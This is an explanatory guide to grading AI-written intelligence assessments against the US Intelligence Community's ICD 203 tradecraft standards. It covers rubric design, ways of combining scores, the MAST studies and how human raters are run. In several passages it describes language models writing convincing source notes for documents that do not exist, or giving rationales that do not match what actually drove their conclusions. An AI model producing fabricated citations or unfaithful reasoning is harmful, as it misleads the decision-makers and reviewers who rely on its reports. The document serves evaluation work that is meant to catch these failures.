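# Grading AI-written intelligence assessments with the US Intelligence Community's analytic standards

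## What the standards require and how ODNI grades products

US intelligence agencies write assessments for officials who have to make decisions, such as whether to move a ship, warn an ally or put sanctions on a bank. A finished assessment is called an analytic product, or simply a report. Since 2007 the agencies have shared one rule for how analysts should write these products, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, regularly grades a sample of products against the directive's nine "analytic tradecraft standards". Tradecraft here means how an analyst handles sources, expresses doubt, weighs rival explanations and argues for a conclusion.

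Language models can now write assessments that look much like an analyst's, and evaluators have begun to grade them against the same nine standards, sometimes using a second language model as the grader. ICD 203 was not written for this purpose. A good grade might mean that the reasoning is good, or only that the text has the right parts in the right places. Telling which is the main difficulty in running such a grading or deciding how far to trust it.

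### Where the standards came from

The standards go back to two failures. The agencies did not uncover al-Qaeda's plans for the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis*, Zulauf (2021), who was ombudsman for analytic objectivity at ODNI from 2018 to 2021, finds the same faults in both cases. He writes that analysts relied on faulty or inadequate intelligence, did not consider alternatives or challenge their assumptions, and let the prevailing view of the threat influence their work. The later standards address these faults by requiring analysts to describe the quality of their sources, assess alternatives, and state their assumptions.

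Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created ODNI. Section 1017 makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for ensuring that the agencies carry out alternative analysis. Section 1020 provides for someone analysts can go to with complaints about bias or political pressure. The grading comes from section 1019, now in the U.S. Code under the title *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. It requires the director to assign a person or office to review finished products regularly and in detail. That person or office may not take part in producing any of them.

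The act had only four tradecraft standards, according to *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024). ICD 203 raised the number to eight in 2007 and to nine in 2015. James Clapper, then the director, signed the current version on January 2, 2015. Two later technical amendments left the nine standards unchanged. One made the ombudsman's post more independent, probably in December 2022 (the printed date, January 2022, must be wrong, because the text cites a memorandum from August 2022). The other requires agency heads to ensure that analysts are trained in the standards every year.

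### The nine standards

Strictly speaking, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of ICD 203, contains five analytic standards. Analysis has to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and informed by all available sources, and it has to follow the nine tradecraft standards. ODNI's rubric deals only with those nine. Their official names are long, so people in the agencies use one-word names, which Bishop lists:

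1. Sourcing. The product describes its sources, data and methods, and how far a reader can trust them: how old the information is, what access a source had, what motive or bias might be at work, whether someone may be practicing deception.
2. Uncertainty. The product states how likely an event is and how good a basis the analyst has for thinking so. It also explains where the doubt comes from and how it affects the analysis.
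3. Distinguishing. A reader can tell reported information from the analyst's assumptions and judgments. Where an assumption carries the argument or fills an important gap, the analyst states it and explains what follows if it is wrong.
4. Alternatives. The product identifies and assesses other plausible explanations or outcomes. This matters most when the uncertainty is large, or when an improbable event would have grave effects.
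5. Relevance. The product deals with something its reader has to deal with, and draws out the implications.
6. Logic. The main message comes first, evidence and coherent reasoning support every judgment, and the text does not contradict itself or pass over important contrary information.
7. Consistency. The product makes clear whether its main judgments repeat earlier published ones, change them, or are the first on the topic. If they have changed, it explains what new information or reasoning led there.
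8. Accuracy. The analyst makes the most accurate judgments the information allows, puts them clearly, and does not avoid a hard call just to escape being wrong.
9. Visual. The product uses a map, table, chart or image where that conveys the point better than prose.

Two of the short names can mislead. Consistency means agreement with earlier products, while internal consistency falls under Logic. The directive's text on Accuracy is mostly about committing to a judgment and stating its likelihood, timing and nature precisely enough that someone can check it later. The grade does not depend on whether the forecast came true, which a rater usually cannot know when the product appears. Experiments are needed to find out whether products that score well are also right more often.

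Nearly all the requirements in the nine standards are worded as "should". The few "musts" are all under Uncertainty, in the rules on likelihood words and confidence levels. ICD 203 also directs analysts to apply the standards in a way that suits the product's purpose, source material, deadline and readers. A half-page item on overnight events, for example, does not need the treatment of alternatives that a long estimate needs. A rater therefore has to judge how much of each standard a product called for, and the directive has no formula for that.

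### Likelihood and confidence

An analyst who wants to express a probability in words must take the words from one of two sets. ICD 203 ties both sets to the same ranges:

| Probability | One set of terms | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
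| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive strongly discourages mixing the two sets in one product. Analysts who do so must add a note that the paired terms mean the same probability. The ranges differ in width, with "likely" covering 25 percentage points and "roughly even chance" only 10. Neighboring ranges share an endpoint, so a probability of exactly 80 percent is both "likely" and "very likely". No term covers a probability of 0 or 100 percent.

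A likelihood term describes how probable an event is, while a confidence level, such as "high confidence", describes how well supported the judgment is, based on the quantity and quality of the source material, the soundness of the logic, and the analyst's understanding of the subject. ICD 203 has no table of numbers for confidence levels, but it says a product must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

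Suppose an analyst thinks a government will probably close a port within the month, based on a single source who heard it second-hand. "We have low confidence that the government is likely to close the port" breaks the rule, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the closure is unlikely. Under the rule, the analyst would write two sentences: "The government is likely to close the port this month. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because it rests on one source with indirect access." The first sentence gives a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and the second gives a reason to treat that estimate as tentative. Confidence can also be high when the outcome is uncertain, as when someone who has inspected a coin carefully has high confidence that the chance of heads is roughly even.

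These rules are the easiest part of ICD 203 for a person or a computer program to check, because much of the checking requires only the text. Judging whether 55 to 80 percent was a sensible estimate requires information beyond the text.

### How ODNI turns the standards into grades

ICD 203 describes good products but contains no scoring levels. Those are in the Rating Scale for Evaluating Analytic Tradecraft Standards, which ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards group developed and last revised, as far as outsiders know, in November 2015. The scale was not public when Tim van Gelder described it in 2019, and Bishop's 2024 paper still cites it at an address on the agencies' internal network. People outside government therefore know it mainly through researchers who have worked with it. Van Gelder, for example, belonged to the SWARM Project, an outside research group that used the scale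 in its own studies.

The document he describes is 26 pages long, with about two pages for each standard. Each standard has a definition, short instructions for choosing a level, and roughly a page of further guidance. Eight of the nine standards are rated Poor (0), Fair (1), Good (2) or Excellent (3). Accuracy is rated unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, with no numbers attached. These names suggest that the rater checks whether the product's judgment is clear and whether it depends on conditions, not whether events proved it right, which fits the directive's text.

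Two raters assess the product, discuss it, and agree on a rating for each standard. A third person then checks the quality of their work. The raters also write comments explaining each rating and how the product's length, purpose, classification and deadline affected what they expected of it. The results go into a database that ODNI uses to produce statistics and reports.

The document has no instruction for combining the nine ratings into one overall score, and van Gelder did not know whether ODNI did so. Without a total, the outcome is a profile: a product might have Excellent for Sourcing, Fair for Alternatives and Poor for Visual, with a paragraph on each. Anyone who meets a single "ICD 203 score" for an AI-written product should know that somebody other than the Rating Scale supplied the arithmetic. (Van Gelder also has objections to how the scale is built, which matter to anyone who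 adapts it.)

ODNI says publicly that it grades hundreds of finished products from all the agencies and interviews senior officials who read them. ICD 203 also requires every agency to run its own evaluation program. Zulauf mentions the programs at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Handy had recently run the one at the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office when writing *Analogical Reasoning in Intelligence Analysis*.

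ODNI also uses the grades in training. Each year, Bishop reports, it publishes exemplary products and points out what earned them their scores. It has handed out tens of thousands of laminated cards that list the standards. Before language models were involved, editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency cut the rubric down to a checklist so that they could tag every correction to a draft with the standard it served. They built the checklist to measure how much editors improve a product, and only later saw that the tags might help analysts too.

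Bishop writes that analytic rigor, as measured by ODNI and agency evaluators, has steadily improved, and that champions of the standards and many critics agree they improve the weakest analysis, if not the best. But the evaluators use the same rubric that analysts have on their cards, so some of the improvement could come from analysts learning what raters look for. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, a 2026 opinion piece, warns of tradecraft becoming a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise".

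### Where the program stands in 2026

ICD 203 is still in force. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, included it as of April 2026, under a notice that all intelligence community policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists' independent list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, still showed the January 2015 version in July 2026, with no successor.

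In December 2025 Congress repealed the requirement that the director brief it every year on the results of the product reviews, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The law still requires the reviews, and ICD 203 still mentions preparing findings for Congress. But the briefing was the only regular account of the program that ODNI had to give Congress by statute, and outsiders never saw much of the program. A separate statutory requirement for annual training in ICD 203 expires in December 2027, though the directive has its own training rule.

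It is not publicly clear what has happened to the Analytic Integrity and Standards group, or how many products anyone at ODNI now grades. In August 2025, ODNI announced that it would shrink by more than 40 percent by the end of the fiscal year (ODNI, 2025). An organization chart from that May, before the cut, still showed the ombudsman and an assistant director for "Mission Performance, Analysis, and Collection". So descriptions of the three-person procedure are best read as accounts of how ODNI designed the system and ran it when outsiders could find out about it.

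Meanwhile, officials have been citing the standards in public disputes. In a fact sheet on the 2025 cuts, ODNI said that a draft of its *Global Trends* report, a long-range forecast it issued every four years, violated tradecraft standards to push a political agenda. In February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 products retracted or substantively revised because they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not politically independent. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the agencies, had picked them out of hundreds from the past decade, and an internal CIA review agreed.

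The CIA posted redacted versions of three of the 19 reports. A former executive reviewer of the President's Daily Brief read them and reached the opposite verdict in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. The reviewer found that the reports had clear judgments, cited their reporting, and drew out implications without recommending policy. Experienced people applied the same standards to the same texts and disagreed about whether the texts met them, so there may be no agreed correct grade for a language model to give.

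### The CIA's AI-written report

On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave a speech on AI and intelligence at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technology and national security. Press coverage soon presented one of his remarks as announcing a milestone. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the strongest claim in its headline, but the article itself says only that the report "may be" the first with no human involvement. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays a Politico story, uses the phrase "fully autonomous".

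The fullest account from a reporter in the room, Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), is more modest. It reports Ellis saying that in the previous year the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. It doesn't mention the absence of humans. That phrase may be a fair summary of something else Ellis said or a journalist's gloss. The kind of report is also uncertain. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an enthusiastic account by someone who heard the speech, calls it a milestone for the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which recruits and runs spies. If that is right, the text may have been a write-up of what a source provided rather than a finished assessment, and the nine standards would hardly apply to it. The evidence supports the claim that the CIA has had AI generate an intelligence report, but not that a machine has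 produced finished analysis on its own.

In the same speech, Ellis said that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic software would help draft key judgments and "compare drafts against tradecraft standards". Semafor reports a two-year timetable. Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But under this plan, the same kind of system will help both write judgments and check whether they meet the standards, at an agency whose products ODNI is supposed to grade.

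Separate standards for AI-written analysis do not seem to be coming. ODNI's *ICD 505*, the intelligence community's January 2025 directive on artificial intelligence, refers back to ICD 203 on analytic bias.

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an incident in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. A false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program circulated across the US military, which started making plans to act. AI had played a part in producing the report. A grading scheme has to be able to handle false claims even when they come first on the page, in plain language, with a likelihood word attached.

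### What it means to trust a score

A model judge is a language model that receives a product and a rubric and returns scores, often with reasons. It is appealing because ODNI's procedure needs three trained people for each product, while a language model can read thousands of products in a day. Most doubts about model judges also apply to human raters.

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent scorings of the same product agree. Van Gelder says a good method gives pretty much the same answer each time someone applies it. Researchers often measure agreement between human raters with an intraclass correlation (ICC), which normally runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. For a model judge, it also matters whether the same model gives the same scores on another day or after a small change in the instructions.

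Scores can be highly reliable and still mean nothing. For example, a program that counted the headings in a product would give the same answer every time. A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which here is the quality of the reasoning. A score can instead track surface form, such as whether the product has source notes, likelihood words and a paragraph headed "Alternatives", regardless of how good their content is. Van Gelder points out that validity is hard to establish for the Rating Scale because there is no independent measure of a product's quality to compare it with. Evaluators can partly address this with known-answer problems, which are test questions whose correct answer they already know or will learn, so they can at least mark the conclusion right or wrong.

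Products from a language model raise a further question, which is whether the rationale is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons match what actually led the model to its conclusion. Suppose a model judges that a missile test is likely and cites three satellite images, but would have reached the same judgment without them because the wording of the question hinted at the answer. The rationale is unfaithful even if the images are real and the argument from them is sound. A decision-maker who later learns that one of the images was misdated will then revise the judgment for a reason that had no part in it. ICD 203 is written on the assumption that a product reports reasoning the analyst actually did. Under Consistency, for instance, the product should make clear what reasoning led to its judgments. Human analysts can also misreport their reasoning, but a colleague can ask them about it.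 Asking a language model produces more text from the same source, which may be no more faithful than the original rationale.

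## Building the scoring sheet

To grade a language model's assessments, an evaluator needs a scoring sheet that lists what to look for, the levels to assign, and a rule for turning the ratings into a result. Most people can't copy ODNI's Rating Scale because it isn't public. Copying it wouldn't be enough anyway, since it was written for human analysts who can look up what their agency published before. The evaluator should finish the sheet before anyone reads the assessments, because it is easy to adjust a standard to fit a text one already likes.

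### What to grade

The simplest choice is to grade the text alone. This stays close to ICD 203, which sets out what characteristics analysis should have rather than how to conduct it, according to the report of the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020). A rater who has only the text can check whether the main message comes first, whether the likelihood words are ones ICD 203 allows, and whether the assessment contradicts itself. But a language model can write a well-formed source note for a document that doesn't exist, and the rater can't detect this from the text.

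A rater who has the sources as well as the text can also check whether each source supports the claim attached to it, and whether the product left out a report that weighed against its conclusions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on AI in investigations that use public sources, shows how much these checks matter. It criticizes the literature for not clearly distinguishing drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. In verified intelligence, a reader can trace every claim to a source, confidence levels are calibrated, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has reviewed the result. None of the papers the survey covers shows a language model meeting that standard in full.

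The most demanding choice adds a record of the searches the model ran, the documents it opened, and its intermediate notes. This record can show that the model opened a contrary report and left it out, or never searched for a rival explanation. The search log is fairly solid evidence because software writes it as the searches happen. The model's notes on its reasoning are weaker evidence because they may not match what led it to its conclusion. The record should get its own rating, since ICD 203 has no standard for working habits and a diligent search could otherwise raise the grade of a bad report.

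For most purposes the text with its sources is the sensible default, but some questions can't be answered from a single product. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit asks how anyone could verify that a model's summaries are objective, independent of political considerations and traceable to their sources. An evaluator can check traceability by reading the documents, but testing political independence would require something like giving the model the same evidence twice, with the governing party's name changed, and seeing whether its judgment changes.

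### Adapting the nine standards

ODNI's directive allows the standards to be adapted to each product, and human raters work out how much to adapt them as they grade. For AI-written assessments, it is better to write a short task card in advance that names the reader, the decision they face, the permitted length, the available sources, and the standards that apply. A length limit constrains analysts and models equally, but a deadline doesn't. A rater may reasonably forgive a thin treatment of alternatives by an analyst who had one hour, but has less reason to forgive it in a model that finishes in two minutes.

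The sourcing standard covers methods as well as sources. An analyst's method is often too ordinary to mention, but readers of a model's assessment need to know which documents the model could search and how recent they were. If an assessment cites four newspaper articles without disclosing that the model could search only newspapers, readers will misjudge the evidence even if it describes the articles perfectly.

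The rules on likelihood words, under Uncertainty, apply unchanged. Confidence is harder to grade because the directive allows it to rest partly on the analyst's understanding of the topic, and nobody can inspect a model's understanding. The sheet should therefore give credit only for reasons a reader can check, such as "one source with indirect access", and not for claims like "extensive knowledge of the region".

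To score Distinguishing, the rater separates reported information from assumptions and judgments. A model's text often also includes factual claims that come from training and can't be traced to any document. For example, "The port handles a third of the country's grain" may be true, but the reader has no source to check. A workable rule is to treat such a claim as an unstated assumption if a judgment depends on it, and to ignore it otherwise.

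Raters can grade relevance only if they know who the product is for. If a product answers "assess the situation at the port", one rater will picture a naval planner and another a grain trader, and they will disagree for that reason alone. The task card prevents this by naming the reader. The logic standard needs little change, except that raters must have the sources to tell whether the product ignored significant contrary information.

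Copying the standards unchanged fails most plainly on consistency. A model without access to earlier products has no evidence of whether its judgments repeat them, change them or are the first on the topic. If it writes "this is our initial coverage", the claim is unsupported, and a careless rater will reward it. The evaluator can mark the standard as not applicable, or supply earlier products to both the model and the rater. The second option makes a better test if at least one earlier judgment no longer fits the new evidence, so that the model has a change to explain. The directive warns against boilerplate here, so "consistent with previous reporting" shouldn't get credit by itself. It also exempts recurrent products, such as daily crisis reports, from having to confirm that nothing has changed.

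The Accuracy standard measures how firmly the product commits to a judgment (unclear, conditioned or unconditioned), not whether the forecast came true. ODNI may not grade it in practice. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, writes that ODNI's evaluators grade every standard except Accuracy, because accuracy is so hard to determine. Riehle spent his career in US intelligence, so his account deserves weight, but it is hard to reconcile with the rubric, which has levels for Accuracy. Perhaps evaluators record the level without counting it as a grade.

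A sheet for models should keep the standard, because graders can check whether an assessment commits to a judgment, and a committed judgment can later be checked against events. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) gives a usable test in its summary of the standard, which is that the product should express absolute probabilities, such as "likely", and not only relative ones, such as "more likely". "The strike makes a closure more likely" is compatible with a closure probability of 2 percent or 90 percent, whereas "A closure this month is likely" can turn out wrong. Riehle describes what happens when analysts don't commit. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments on communist intentions and classed 25 as proved correct, 3 as incorrect and 8 as "not yet proved incorrect". Its reviewers admitted that some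 of the judgments were so equivocal that they left a wide margin of error.

Other scoring sheets define "Accuracy" differently. Ariadne's *LLM-rubric scoring of analytic standards (ICD-203)* (2026), a design note for a software project, uses it to score whether claims go beyond the evidence. That is also worth checking, but "Accuracy" scores from different sheets may measure unrelated things.

The visual standard applies only "where appropriate", which excludes models that can only produce text and questions with nothing to map or chart. For these cases, the sheet needs a "not applicable" mark that is distinct from zero. The evaluator should decide from the task whether the standard applies, because a rater who decides after reading will tend to excuse good products that lack a map and penalize bad ones.

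### Van Gelder's objections

Van Gelder says the Rating Scale contains much accumulated wisdom, but he doubts that its design is sound. Several of his objections also apply to ICD 203, so any new sheet will have the same problems unless its author addresses them.

Van Gelder points out that some standards bundle several attributes together. A product can describe its sources meticulously and never mention its methods, so two raters who agree on every fact about it can still disagree on whether it gets a 1 or a 2 for Sourcing. Evaluators can fix this by scoring the parts separately and setting a rule for combining them, for example that the rating for Sourcing can be at most one level above its weakest part. He warns that splitting standards makes the rubric longer and grading more laborious, so it is best to split only where products actually do well on one part and poorly on another. Yes-or-no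 questions help reduce the extra work. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source Python library for grading model outputs, lets an evaluator mix such questions with ordered scales and give each its own weight.

The Alternatives and Logic standards also overlap. Much intelligence work is inference to the best explanation, in which an analyst accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. This kind of argument requires weighing the rivals, so a product that skips them fails both standards. Van Gelder suggests perhaps merging the two, at least in some situations, but that would hide which fault the product has. A simpler fix is to assign each fault to one standard. Missing or badly tested rivals count under Alternatives, while contradictions and reasons that don't support the main judgment count under Logic.

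The standards also overlap on indicators, the observable events that would change an assessment. The directive calls for them under Uncertainty, Distinguishing and Alternatives, so a product that omits them could lose points three times, and a model that has learned to add a paragraph on them could gain points three times. The sheet should score indicators once, and the scale in the next part does so under Alternatives.

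Van Gelder also finds the levels too vague to tell apart. Whole textbooks on assessing arguments don't always agree, so a novice can't learn from a couple of pages whether an argument is Fair or Good. Experts who follow the same pages have to check things they would otherwise have dismissed at a glance. Since better adjectives won't fix this, it helps to define each level by questions that a rater can answer by pointing at a passage, and to attach an example to each level.

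Van Gelder's objection about how much work rating takes is the most serious one for anyone with many products to grade. The Rating Scale requires a rater to verify that every virtue is present. To verify that a product has dealt properly with the implications of an alternative, the rater first has to work out what those implications are. He thinks the rater's job may be as large as the writer's.

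Van Gelder (2019), in *What might an alternative to the ODNI Rating Scale be like*, describes a way around this devised by his SWARM colleague Ashley Barnett. In the "Flaws" method, a product starts with full marks and loses them for specific faults. The rater works from a list of flaw types, such as misjudging a source's reliability, and describes each flaw, gives its location where possible, and estimates its severity. A single fatal flaw is enough for an overall rating of Poor. A competent rater can stop early with a bad product, and the author gets a list of things to repair. Van Gelder also hopes that looking for specific flaws will make raters less susceptible to fluent writing, which would be especially valuable for AI-written assessments.

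His group was still early in developing the method at the time, and it covered only the quality of reasoning. A rater who barely reads the product will also find no flaws and give it full marks, a weakness that a checklist of virtues doesn't have. A sensible sheet therefore uses both approaches. Positive tests suit things that are quick to confirm, such as a clear opening judgment. A flaw list suits Logic, where nobody can verify every virtue. For AI-written products, the list should include faults like an invented source or a citation that doesn't support its sentence. Raters should have to record which passages they checked, even if they found nothing wrong.

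Raters can also do without levels. Van Gelder (2019), in *Where might better ratings come from*, mentions a "forced choice" method his team was testing, in which raters only say which of two reports is better. With enough such choices, each report gets an overall quality rating. This is attractive for deciding which of two models writes better assessments, but less useful for deciding whether a particular report is fit to send, because the better of two reports may still be bad.

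### The Alternatives standard written out

Alternatives is a good standard to write out in full, because it is so easy to fake with one paragraph. The scale below is a proposal based on the wording of ICD 203, and ODNI's own level descriptions may differ. It uses five tests:

| Test | What the rater looks for |
|---|---|
| Rival | The product names at least one explanation or outcome that an informed person could believe and that can't be true if the main judgment is true. |
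| Evidence | The product gives the best evidence for the rival and a specific reason for ranking it below the main judgment, and the sources bear both out. |
| Weight | The product states how likely the rival is, or what it would mean for the reader. Its likelihood terms don't contradict each other. |
| Indicator | The product names something observable that would make a rival more or less likely. |
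| Coverage | Every rival on a list that the evaluators drew up beforehand appears in the product and passes Evidence and Weight. |

The rating follows from the tests:

| Level | Rule |
|---|---|
| Poor (0) | No rival passes the Rival test. |
| Fair (1) | At least one rival passes the Rival test, but none also passes both Evidence and Weight. |
| Good (2) | At least one rival passes Rival, Evidence and Weight, but the product fails Indicator or Coverage. |
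| Excellent (3) | The product passes all five tests. |

For example, a product's main judgment might be that a government is likely to close a port to all ships this month. "Other outcomes remain possible" would be Poor because it names no outcome. "Alternatively, the government may be bluffing to win concessions and will leave the port open" would be Fair because it is a genuine alternative, but the product includes no analysis of it.

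The passage becomes Good if it continues: "The port authority is still selling berths for next month, which fits a bluff. We judge a bluff unlikely, however, because the government has already moved its own grain shipments to another harbor at considerable expense." To be Excellent, the product also has to address the other rival on the evaluators' list, a closure to foreign ships only. It might call this very unlikely because the minister who proposed it has since resigned and the customs service lacks the staff to sort ships by flag. It also has to name an indicator, such as refunds of berth fees, which would make a bluff less likely.

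The likelihood terms for mutually exclusive outcomes can fit together only if the lower ends of their ranges add up to no more than 100 percent. Here "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" have lower ends of 55, 20 and 5, which add up to 80, so the terms are compatible. If the closure had been rated "very likely" and the bluff a "roughly even chance", the lower ends would add up to 130.

The scoring sheet includes coverage because a model, like a person, can choose a weak alternative and refute it. The evaluators should use the sources to list only the alternatives that would matter to the reader, and do this before they see any product. If a product contains a good alternative they missed, they should add it to the list and regrade every product on that question. The scale gives no credit for the number of alternatives, since a language model can produce twenty as easily as two.

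A rater can apply Rival, Weight and Indicator with little more than the text. Evidence requires the sources, and Coverage requires someone who has studied them. An evaluator who grades only the text should cap the rating at Fair or give it another name, because nobody has checked what separates Fair from Good. The list may be empty for a short item on an event that has clearly happened, in which case the standard doesn't apply.

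### Combining the ratings

The Rating Scale leaves a product with a profile, and van Gelder expects that managers will always want to boil it down to a single number. How they do it can decide which report wins. Consider two invented reports:

| Standard | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 3 | 2 |
| Uncertainty | 3 | 2 |
| Distinguishing | 3 | 2 |
| Alternatives | 2 | 2 |
| Relevance | 3 | 2 |
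| Logic | 0 | 2 |
| Consistency | 2 | 2 |
| Visual | 1 | 0 |

Report A is beautifully sourced, and its conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. Report B is decent throughout and has no chart. Accuracy isn't in the table because its levels have no numbers. Four ways of combining the ratings give these results:

| Method | Report A | Report B | Better report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17 of 24 | 14 of 24 | A |
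| Weighted sum, Logic counted three times | 17 of 30 | 18 of 30 | B |
| Minimum of 2 on Logic | rejected | accepted | B |
| Product | 0 | 0 | neither |

The illogical report gets the higher total. As van Gelder says, adding up the ratings makes every standard optional, since a product can make up for terrible logic with points from other standards. It also gives a chart as much weight as a sound argument. A plain average has the same defects.

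A large enough weight on Logic can reverse the ranking. If Logic counts twice as much as each other standard, A still wins by 17 to 16. The two reports tie at two and a half times, and B wins above that. Nobody has a principled way to say whether the right weight is 2 or 3, and van Gelder adds that the right weights probably depend on the situation. An evaluator who picks weights after seeing the scores can therefore make either report win.

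Most people believe that no amount of good sourcing makes up for a lack of logic, and a minimum requirement expresses this more directly. Van Gelder credits his colleague Mark Burgman with this approach and gives a stricter example, in which a product is Excellent overall only if it is Excellent on Logic and at least Good on everything else. According to Riehle, the DIA similarly sorts the characteristics of a good product into critical, required and "when appropriate". Clear, logical argumentation is critical, while freedom from typos is only required. Riehle doesn't say that a product fails if it lacks a critical characteristic, so this is a precedent for ranking the criteria but not necessarily for setting minimums. Minimums should also be used sparingly. If all eight standards had a minimum of 2, B would fail because it lacks a chart.

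If the ratings are multiplied, a report needs at least 1 on every standard to score above zero, which is why both reports get zero. If the evaluators remove Visual because it doesn't apply, A still gets 0 and B gets 128, the product of its seven ratings of 2. The maximum is 2,187, so a report rated Good on every standard gets less than 6 percent of the available score. Taking the seventh root brings B back to 2, or Good, but few readers will want to work through a seventh root to understand a grade.

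The best way to grade a model's reports is probably to require at least a 2 on both Logic and Sourcing, then give the full profile for the products that pass. Sourcing needs its own minimum because a report with invented sources can still be logical. Accuracy can be another condition, so that a product with an unclear main judgment goes back for revision. Numbering Accuracy's levels would be a mistake, because a conditioned judgment ("if the talks fail, a closure is likely") is sometimes the most honest one available. If a total is needed, it should leave out standards that don't apply and lower the maximum to match, from 24 to 21 when Visual doesn't apply.

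### Grading the system instead of the report

Before chatbots were common, a group backed by ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security applied the same nine standards to AI tools themselves. Blasch and colleagues presented the resulting Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) in 2021. They adapted the criteria for software from a Homeland Security form for evaluating human analysis, and kept the ratings from 0 to 3. Under Alternatives, for example, evaluators rate how well the system can identify and assess plausible alternative results.

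Blasch and colleagues illustrate the table with notional scorecards for three tools. ACT, which links chat messages to moving objects in surveillance video, gets 0 on Alternatives, but they still judge it sufficient because its users work in real time and have no time to consider options. This is a reasonable use of a profile, and a single total would not allow it. Another tool, WATCHMAN, gets 3 on Alternatives because it "provides top 20 assessments" and 3 on Logic because it uses "high-order Bayesian methods". These scores reflect features of the software, not whether the twenty assessments are plausible or whether any particular conclusion follows from its evidence.

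Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) tested the table experimentally in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*. They built two tools, each with one version designed to score high on MAST and another designed to score low. Facewise compares a traveler's face with an ID photo, and 146 airport security officers used it to judge 80 pairs of faces. READIT groups and summarizes documents, and 23 Homeland Security intelligence analysts used it to find the cause of a fictional terrorist threat and write a 250-word report. Each participant used one version, then rated it on the nine standards from 1 to 4 and answered questionnaires about trust.

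The versions designed to score high did so. For Facewise, they averaged 26.5 out of 36, compared with 21.0 for the stripped-down version. For READIT, the averages were 27.8 and 19.9. People who gave a tool high MAST ratings also tended to trust it. The ratings accounted for 31 to 37 percent of the variation in trust scores for Facewise and about 60 percent for READIT.

But the participants did not do their jobs measurably better. Officers with the high-scoring Facewise were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, and they took about two seconds longer per decision. Analysts with the high-scoring READIT wrote reports that were slightly further from the correct answer, scoring 2.82 against 3.33 on the researchers' scale. That difference means little with only 11 and 12 analysts in the two groups. The study offers no evidence that a better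 scorecard leads to better analysis, though it could easily have missed a real benefit.

The ratings are somewhat suspect because participants saw each question next to a description of the relevant feature, so they were partly rating the description. Analysts gave the high-scoring READIT 2.91 out of 4 on Alternatives because it had a button that reordered a chart to put related topics together. The version without the button got 1.25. Reordering a chart is very different from weighing a rival hypothesis. The link between these ratings and trust is also weaker than it looks, since the same people gave both ratings in one sitting, and anyone who liked the tool would probably rate it higher on both. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine whether people's trust matched how well the systems performed.

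A related paper, *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), turns MAST into a step-by-step method for designing such tools, with the two versions of READIT as its case study. The table is probably most useful for design. A buyer can use it to check whether a tool shows its sources or expresses uncertainty, and a developer can add what is missing. A tool that scores 3 for Sourcing can still produce a report that cites the wrong document, so each report needs its own grade.

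## Scoring with human raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, but evaluators usually judge automatic methods by how well they match human scores, so it matters how much human raters agree with each other. The best evidence comes from an experiment with ODNI's own Rating Scale, in which a single rater's score depended more on the rater than on the report. It took at least three raters to get a usable average.

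### Running the grading

The evaluator first recruits raters who had no part in producing the reports, as US law requires of ODNI's reviewers. This rules out whoever wrote the model's instructions. If the raters must judge whether a report missed an important alternative, at least one of them has to know the subject.

Training should use sample reports that aren't part of the test. Each rater scores a sample alone, then the group compares scores and discusses the differences until it agrees on how to interpret the scoring sheet. The evaluator adds these rulings to the sheet, for example that "a Western official" counts as a described source only if the report explains what access the official had. The group then repeats the exercise with another sample.

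Once the real scoring begins, raters work alone. ODNI has two raters agree on a rating, which hides how far apart they started. It is better to record independent ratings first and have raters discuss only those that differ by at least two levels. The evaluator should keep the ratings from before and after discussion, because only the independent ones can be used to measure reliability.

Raters shouldn't know which reports a model wrote. The evaluator should put every report into the same template, because a model's layout habits can identify it even after its name is removed. The wording should stay the same, since raters are grading it. After the grading, the evaluator can ask raters to guess who or what wrote each report. If they do much better than chance, the blinding failed, and the evaluator should report that with the results. Different people should grade the log of the model's searches,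 because seeing it would tell raters that a model wrote the report.

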